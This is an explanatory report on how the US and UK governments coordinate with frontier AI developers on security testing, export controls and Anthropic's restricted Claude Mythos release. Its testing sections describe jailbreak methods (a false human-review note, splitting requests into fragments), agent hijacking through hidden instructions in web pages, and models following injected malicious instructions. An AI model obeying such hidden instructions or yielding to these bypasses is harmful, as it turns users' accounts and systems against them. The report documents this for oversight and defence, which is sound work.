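# Government coordination with frontier AI developers on security capabilities, and how it differs from regulatory control

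## What governments and AI developers coordinate on, and what counts as control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, and some of their capabilities now interest intelligence agencies as much as customers. Governments have responded mostly by cooperating with the companies. Britain started early, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests going back to November 2023. The US Commerce Department has had public testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 (Tillipman 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). Governments also have coercive powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, most likely under export-control law, and the company took both offline for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill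 Switch for Frontier AI*).

### Security capabilities

A security capability is something a model can do that matters to national security. The most familiar example is hacking. A model that reads code well can find, for instance, a flaw in hospital records software that lets an outsider take over the machine it runs on. A model that is good at mathematics might break an encryption scheme by discovering a quick way to recover its secret key. In biology, a model can help with laboratory work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols.

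All of these skills have legitimate uses. A defender who finds a software flaw first can write the patch. Cryptographers test whether a new scheme is sound by trying to break it, and a vaccine researcher needs the same help with a failed experiment as someone growing a pathogen to do harm. Governments therefore cannot just ask developers to remove these skills. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools and so weaken national security. Much of the coordination is instead about who gets a capable model first and how long defenders have it before everyone else does.

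A head start helps more in some fields than in others. A software company can send a patch to its users within days. Biology has no equivalent of a patch, and Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there. But an attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and experts disagree about how much a model's advice changes the overall risk.

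### Using a model and holding its weights

Most people use frontier models through a company's servers, so the company can read requests and answers, tighten its filters, close an account or switch the model off.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the ways a host can intervene in a model it serves and notes that none of them is available after a download. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer also can no longer detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source.

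Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual users, but a determined user can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Stolen weights would be similarly hard to recall. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

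If officials discover a danger in a served model after release, they can still ask the company to act, and it can do so within hours. With published weights, any review has to come before release. Open models also limit the benefit of holding back a served one. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks, so restricting a closed model probably gives defenders months rather than years.

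The distinction between a model's weights and remote use of the model also matters in law. Weights fit American export rules fairly well because they are the technology itself. Rozenshtein notes that those rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and that it is far from clear whether remote use of a model is an export.

A company that serves a model relies on safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from helping with dangerous tasks. Developers filter the model's inputs and outputs, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and train the model to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a way to bypass these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although its experts now need more time to find one for some models and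 kinds of request. Safeguards therefore make misuse harder but do not rule it out. How serious a jailbreak must be before a government should step in is a matter of judgement, and officials and developers disagreed about it in 2026.

With weights the problem is worse. Whoever holds them can retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing.

### What each side needs from the other

Developers know what a new model can do months before anyone else, and they can give testers versions the public never sees. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing such a model measures what it can do, which is also what a thief or a successful jailbreaker would get.

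Bengio and colleagues point out that governments have access to classified threat intelligence that AI developers lack, and that data on how states use AI is often classified as well. Governments also employ specialists in weapons and codebreaking, and they have their own networks to defend. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for wider access to AI security tools, including frontier models where appropriate, for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Governments also have legal powers, and companies would usually rather know early how officials mean to use them.

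The exchange is uneven. A writer for Just Security argued that a government which declines to regulate the strongest AI companies ends up dependent on them, even when it may be in open dispute with them. Public funding for testing is also limited. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American testing body's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) puts it at $15 million and cites an outside estimate that the body needs $84 million a year to do its work under the administration's own AI plan. On either figure, the government relies heavily on the companies to learn what their models can do.

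### The range from information to licence

Coordination means that a government and a developer share information, test models or plan a release together, and the developer may lawfully refuse. Access control covers any limit on who may use a model or hold its weights, whether a company or a government sets it. A firm that offers a model only to vetted customers is therefore practising access control, even if no official is involved. In a pre-release review, a government or assessors it recognises examine a model before it is released. The review is mandatory if releasing the model without it is unlawful. Licensing forbids an activity until the government permits it.

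Between an exchange of information and a licence there are several intermediate forms, and they differ most clearly in what a refusal brings.

| Form | What happens | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Company and government exchange findings about models or threats | No legal consequence |
| Joint testing | Government experts examine a model under an agreement | No legal consequence; officials lose their early look |
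| Request | Officials ask the company to delay, limit or withdraw something | No legal consequence from the refusal itself |
| Condition of government business | Agencies require or prefer suppliers that take part | The company may lose contracts |
| Duty to report | A rule obliges the company to disclose test results or incidents | The company breaks the rule, though it may still be free to release |
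| Order | An agency directs a company to do or stop something under an existing power | Penalties, unless a court blocks the order |
| Licence | The law forbids release without permission | Release is unlawful |

The table runs roughly in order of legal force, which doesn't match how much each item could cost a company. For a company with large federal contracts, losing that business could hurt far more than a penalty for failing to file a report.

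The United States has used most of these forms and dropped one. President Biden issued an executive order that required companies to share safety test results with the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry. President Trump scrapped the requirement, according to Axios. His own order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary review and includes a clause stating that the section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

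Some measures fit two rows. For example, the Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs an export licence. The letter is both an order to that company and a licence requirement, and it does not apply to the rest of the industry.

### Why a request can bind

When a government makes a request, a company considers what officials might do if it refuses, as well as what the law says about requests. Suppose the government asks a company to delay a model by a month, which would cost the company $10 million, and an order to withdraw the model would cost it $100 million (both figures are invented). If the company thinks a refusal has a one in five chance of bringing such an order, refusing has an expected cost of $20 million, so agreeing is cheaper. Officials can influence the company this way without making a threat, as long as it knows they have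 this power and has seen them use it.

A government can also back a request with powers it holds over other matters. Ball and Frazier wrote in *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026) that the administration had no authority to mandate the vetting of frontier models. It did have authority over exports and its own purchases. Tillipman describes how an agency can use purchasing alone to press firms to join a voluntary review. The agency can make participation a minimum condition for a contract or score participants higher, and a firm that sells to a federal contractor can find the same terms in that customer's contracts. Her precedent is FedRAMP, the federal security check for cloud services, which began as guidance and quickly became a practical requirement for selling to the government.

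AI companies had also seen the government label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and tell agencies to stop using its technology after a contract dispute earlier in 2026. According to former White House adviser David Sacks, officials asked the company in June to fix a weakness in a model or withdraw it, and the government imposed the export restriction after the company refused.

The Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, concludes that the restriction is now an implicit threat behind every later request, and that the administration's separate steps together amount to a licensing system. The first conclusion is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders can't tell whether a company complies out of fear or because it thinks the request is sensible. Tillipman herself gives other motives for complying: developers who join early help write the terms, and a working voluntary system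 is their best argument against a compulsory one. The second conclusion overlooks a legal difference, since a developer that refuses a request might face trouble, but a licensing system would make it illegal to release a model without approval.

A company can challenge an order in court, and a court did temporarily block both the supply-chain label and the ban on Anthropic's technology. A phone call gives the company much less to challenge. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) worry more about this informal pressure than about a formal review. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, they argue that without a settled process, the government gets access through back channels, on terms that change from case to case.

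### The bodies involved

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, but most of the literature uses the older name. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government and advertises "priority access to top models". The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects classified American systems. Under the June order, its director decides which models count as especially capable in cyber operations.

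The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, handles export controls. The Commerce Secretary invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who works from the White House, to help run CAISI, according to a report by The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force, a newer White House task force under the Director of National Intelligence, now sits above several of these bodies. It agreed dates with six companies in December 2026 for a set of pledges that remain voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

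### Six questions for each case

So many bodies and kinds of pressure are involved that just calling an arrangement "voluntary" explains little about it. Asking the same six questions about each case makes the cases comparable.

1. Who starts it? A developer that comes forward can choose its moment. When an agency makes the first move, it often has a particular worry already.
2. What is tested? Examiners may measure what the bare model can do, or how well its safeguards hold, and a model can do badly on one count and well on the other.
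3. Who decides? The answer can be unclear even to those involved. After talks with OpenAI over one release, the White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the company's decision, Axios reported.
4. What happens on disagreement? Some arrangements provide for an appeal or a second opinion. In others the stronger party gets its way.
5. What legal force does the outcome have? This is the question that the table of forms answers, and it needs asking separately from what a refusal would cost in practice.
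6. What does the public learn? Officials finished the American framework for voluntary testing in August 2026 and had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. CAISI, for its part, has stopped publishing its research.

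## Testing agreements between developers and government institutes

The US government's first systematic attempt to learn about unreleased models was a reporting requirement. President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Secretary to require information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that did very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model met this definition even if safeguards kept users from these capabilities, for example by making the public version refuse to help design a chemical weapon.

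Officials can't measure what a model can do before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for capability until the Commerce Department chose a better measure. Companies had to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days, but real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity and take longer.

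The reports had to cover training plans, who held the model weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave or reveal flaws. The order, which was based on the Defense Production Act, did not require a company to hand over a model or wait for a response before releasing one. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it.

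### From two developers to five

The testing agreements went further than the order because they gave officials access to the model itself, but companies did not have to sign them. Britain's earlier experience showed how much such testing depends on companies' goodwill. In April 2024, five months after the British institute started work, Politico reported that several leading companies had not yet let it test a model before release.

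The US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the agreements, and in June 2025 it renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a mission focused on national security and industry standards. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

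Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach of fast innovation without guardrails. That fairly describes the administration's public attitude, but the testing had never stopped, and most of the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI reported in May must have predated the new agreements.

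The announced American agreements therefore cover five developers. Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that, as of 24 June 2026, Meta had still not signed one and the White House was publicly urging it to do so. Meta has published the weights of many of its earlier models, which makes testing new ones before release especially important. Chinese developers have no such agreements with CAISI, which can test their models only after public release.

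In 2025, Britain signed its own memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These are statements of intent rather than contracts.

An agreement also doesn't guarantee that officials will test every model. NIST describes the American agreements as enabling evaluations before release, but in its announcement it mentions no number of models, minimum period or penalty for skipping an evaluation.

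### How a test works

The developer decides when testing starts. It usually gives the institute remote access before the planned release, often to a version that is still in training, so the final model can differ a little from the one officials examined. The length of access also varies. When the American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they warned in both reports that they had had limited time for testing and that the results should not be taken as a finding that the model was safe to release.

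Testers can measure a model's capabilities using the version without safeguards that developers often supply. To find out how well the safeguards work, they also need the version customers will get and some versions with partial safeguards. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given the two institutes a range of configurations, from completely unprotected to fully protected. It also shared details of how its filters worked and let testers see the scores the filters assigned to each message. Testers can use those scores to tell whether an attack failed narrowly or by a wide margin, and so whether it is worth refining.

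Tests of hacking ability mostly use practice targets. Testers set up a computer with a known weakness, hide a string of text on it, and give the model tools and a limited budget of steps. If the model retrieves the string, it has broken in. The score is the share of attempts that succeed. Harder tests link many machines, so the model has to get through a whole network as a real intruder would. In biology and chemistry, testers ask questions about laboratory work and compare the model's answers with those of specialists.

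A low score on any of these tests can mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers didn't find the right tools and instructions for it. A capability test therefore gives a lower limit on what the model can do, and more testing time tends to raise that limit.

Testing on some subjects is too sensitive for an ordinary office. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models will be tested in classified environments, while NIST says only that the agreements support such testing. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The NSA has its own classified benchmarks under the June 2026 order.

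Testers measure safeguards by how long an expert needs to get around them. The British institute compared two models released six months apart, looking for universal jailbreaks that would unlock help with biological weapons. The expert needed about ten minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. This measure is rough because it depends on the expert and what they already know, but it lets testers compare one release with the next.

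After testing, the institute sends its findings to the developer. Other agencies may see them through the taskforce. The public may get a paragraph in the system card (the document a company publishes with a new model) or sometimes a separate report. The developer doesn't have to act on the findings, and NIST describes the results of the testing as "voluntary product improvements".

### What the published tests found

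The clearest case of a test leading to a repair concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product released in July 2025 that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product. OpenAI reported that September, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, that the testers had found two new conventional software security flaws. The flaws seemed useless at first because other protections blocked their use. The testers then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business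 day of the report.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to act quickly here, since the victims would have been its own customers. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if a finding called for a costly delay.

UK AISI's work on biological safeguards in the same year was slower and more repetitive. Its testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, some of which led to engineering fixes or retraining of the filters. At Anthropic, government testers got past early filters with tricks such as a false note saying that a human had already reviewed the conversation. They also found a universal jailbreak that split harmful requests into harmless-looking fragments. Anthropic wrote that one of the attacks led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching only that vulnerability.

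To measure capability in its April 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the British institute used a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert around 20 hours. It had recently run the same simulation on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the result shows that the model can complete the attack but is a poor guide to how often it would.

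The testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got past the model's safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it sent back prevented the institute from checking whether the final ones worked. OpenAI released the model without that check and reported the problem in the model's system card.

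CAISI needed no permission to evaluate models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. For the evaluation, published in September 2025, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models on its own servers and compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks. In the hijacking tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions, for example by sending phishing emails or running malware in a simulated environment. When testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

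Part of that gap may exist because bare weights have no filters around them. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to download the model, since they would get the bare weights too. It matters more for the broader claim that American developers train their models to be safer. The weights were already public, so there was also no private report or repair before release.

### The nuclear classifier

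One joint project went beyond finding weaknesses and produced a safeguard. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting to find out whether they could reveal dangerous nuclear information. A private company is badly placed to test this alone because it can't lawfully access the secrets needed to check the answers.

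The NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. The NNSA's knowledge is classified, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations. So the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs it could share, and Anthropic used the list to write several hundred artificial conversations for testing. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of about 96%.

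Those figures come from a test set in which dangerous conversations were common, but such conversations are extremely rare in real use. Suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear-related conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. A few hundred artificial examples can't rule out an error rate that low. Anthropic did see false alarms after deploying the classifier, when news from the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons. It addressed this by using a second system to review groups of related conversations together, which made the innocent context easier to see.

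The classifier still shows what a government can contribute without legal power. The NNSA supplied knowledge that Anthropic could not get elsewhere, and Anthropic kept control of its product and its users' data. Anthropic also said it would share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### Who tests first

For two years the American and British institutes mostly worked alongside each other. In September 2026 the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico broke the story on 24 September and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not reply to either outlet's request for comment, so the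 only American explanation comes from an unnamed senior official, who told Politico that the firms were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

The second half of that explanation is hard to reconcile with the two institutes' joint testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, in which the American institute did not go first. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported the official's other reason, that US systems should be secure before partners receive the models. This reason has some merit, since each additional holder of a model is another place from which it could leak. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and the British testers had a good record of finding vulnerabilities that American companies then fixed.

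It is only partly clear how far the companies complied. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had no access. But Anthropic's announcement had limited that model to a set of American organisations and promised to work with the government on adding foreign partners, so Britain's exclusion may have been one result of a wider restriction. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to the models that the two companies launched on 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Neither company confirmed it. Once those models were on sale, the British institute could in principle use them like any other customer, but it could have lost time with them before release and possibly access to the versions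 with safeguards removed.

The request was not backed by any published order. But it came only three months after the export restriction on Anthropic's models, and British civil servants are foreign nationals.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so that developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, noted that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to questions. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain and wrote that the British government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. Britain's institute has the money and staff to test frontier models, but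 the models come from American companies, and the US government showed in September that it could interrupt access with a request.

### Testing without the power to stop a release

Critics say that the institutes get access too briefly and can't block anything, that the American institute is too small, and that the public sees too little. Defenders answer that developers share more with a body that can't punish them. Both sides can point to evidence from the tests so far.

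Short access limits some kinds of test more than others. Six hours was enough to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, so a brief test can reveal weak protections. It is much less useful for showing that a model is not dangerous, because the testers may have run out of time before they found the right approach. A one-week test that finds nothing alarming therefore gives officials little evidence that the model is safe.

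The institutes cannot stop a release, and the cases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.5 give conflicting evidence on whether they need that power. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in a day without being compelled to. But it released GPT-5.5 before anyone outside the company had confirmed that the repair to that model worked, and the institute could not require another test. A company can also skip testing before release altogether. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave UK AISI access only afterwards, according to *Time* magazine. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking an international commitment. Google denied this and faced no further consequences.

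The complaint about size applies mainly to the American body. CAISI averaged about two evaluations a month from its first agreements in August 2024 to May 2026, a lot for an organisation that ABC News calls "tiny". Its leadership has also been unstable. In May 2026 it had a newly appointed director, Chris Fall, but by November it had no permanent leader.

Secrecy is easier to justify for some test findings than for others. A detailed account of an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers, and developers would stop supplying unreleased models if their rivals could read about them. Neither reason applies to summary scores for a model already on sale. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people should be able to judge high-stakes AI outputs by evidence they can verify, rather than having to trust institutions. Because CAISI has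 stopped publishing its research, outsiders depend largely on what companies choose to disclose about their own tests. OpenAI was candid about GPT-5.5, but a company with worse results would have less reason to disclose them.

The defenders' reply does fit the access that developers have granted. Executive Order 14110 had the force of law but required only reports. Under the voluntary agreements, developers gave government institutes access to unprotected models, filter scores and internal documents. A company that gave a regulator the same access would have to worry that the material might become evidence against it. There is a precedent in aviation, where American pilots report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA because NASA can't take away their licences.

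But the Federal Aviation Administration, which can take them away, pays for the programme. The precedent supports keeping the testers separate from the enforcers, but not doing without enforcers. The reply also doesn't explain why some developers stayed away. Meta faced no regulator at CAISI either, and it had still not signed an agreement by late June 2026.

The United States has been moving away from this separation. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters, which cited The Information. A White House official gave coordination problems as a reason. By November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Cairncross's office asked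 developers to keep their models from Britain. A developer that gives CAISI an unprotected model now has to assume that the people who receive the results may also decide what to ask of the developer next.

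## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can withhold its own model from release, a power that government testers don't have. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, and gave access to selected defenders through its Project Glasswing programme. No law required the restriction, and Anthropic presented the decision as its own.

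Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Participants were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

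Anthropic also wrote that it had held "ongoing discussions" with US officials about what the model could do in attack and defence. It gave no dates and mentioned no government role in choosing partners. UK AISI had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. By late April about 50 organisations had access to the model, and The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* listed the NSA among them. Both governments could therefore examine the model themselves, but there is no public sign that either was involved in choosing the first partners.

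### What the model could do

To break into a system, an attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, a working way to use that flaw. Writing exploits takes scarce expertise, and earlier Claude models almost never managed it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits as a primary reason for restricting its release.

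*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at exploiting flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and got partial control in 29 more cases. The paper doesn't give exact numbers of attempts, so readers can't calculate success rates, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. These exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone. To take over someone's computer, an attacker would also have to escape the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the machine. In a separate case, Mythos Preview chained four flaws into an exploit that escaped the sandbox.

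Another test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The researchers ran each model once on each entry point and graded the worst crash it could cause, from 1 for a basic crash to 5 for complete control of the program's execution. Opus 4.6's best result was a single level 3 crash. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

A model can do well on known flaws by remembering them from its training data, so the researchers also had Mythos Preview look for zero-days, flaws the software's developers don't know about. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain a vulnerability. Separate copies then worked through the files, starting with the highest-ranked. Each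 copy read the code, ran the program to test suspected flaws, and wrote up anything it found with a demonstration. A final copy threw out reports that were wrong or trivial.

This process turned up a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which ranges of the data have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each range was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could send a start value so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed and the machine crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen other problems.

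All of this comes from Anthropic's own staff. The main outside check is the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level practice tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step network attack, which GPT-5.5 later completed too. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Its results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who spent more time and money might do better.

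The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six of ten.

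### How a developer controls access

In April, Anthropic's main control was the list of partners. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity part of the model's system card, adds that automated classifiers monitored use for prohibited activity. By October the company had built a standing system with published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
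|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, such as to review an appeal. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also provide evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a past test report, and attest that it runs background checks on staff. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the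 target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic can check a certificate against a public register, but it has to rely on the applicant's word for much of the rest.

Approved users get the same models in every tier, but the filters block less in higher tiers. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are forbidden in every tier. Participants must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. This requirement has kept most Amazon Bedrock customers out of the programme, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated warnings. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Organisations that it rejects can reapply after seven days.

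Another method is to give users no direct access to the model. In August Anthropic began putting Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside security products. Customers run the product on their own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access. This approach could reach many small organisations that would never get through full vetting, though it is little use for unusual investigations that need a conversation with the model.

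OpenAI had started its own programme on 5 February, two months before Glasswing, with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, it extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version of its model, for the most thoroughly vetted users. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", fairly obviously criticizing Anthropic, though without naming it.

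Anthropic kept its strongest model off the market, while OpenAI sold its strongest general model to everyone and varied the safeguards by user. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how this worked for GPT-5.5. An ordinary user who asked for a program demonstrating a published security flaw got a refusal or a safer substitute, while a verified defender got the program. Only users of GPT-5.5-Cyber could have the model run it against a live target. OpenAI had trained that version mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

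Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches then converged. Anthropic opened its lowest tier to individuals. OpenAI delayed its model Astra after finding critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In October, OpenAI also adopted the argument for giving defenders a head start, describing in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* a "defender's window" before advanced hacking tools become widely available.

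### What defenders did with the time

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They cite as a precedent the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large amounts of random input until something breaks. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. Still, they think attackers could gain a short-term advantage if developers release models carelessly. A restricted release is meant to help defenders through that period.

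For this to work, someone has to confirm each flaw, report it, write a patch and get users to install it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, point out that a published patch helps attackers find the bug, which they can then exploit against anyone who hasn't updated. A capable model makes this easier, so a fix can briefly increase the danger for people who are slow to install it.

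Companies that control their own code did well with Mythos Preview. In a progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand vulnerabilities its partners had fixed.

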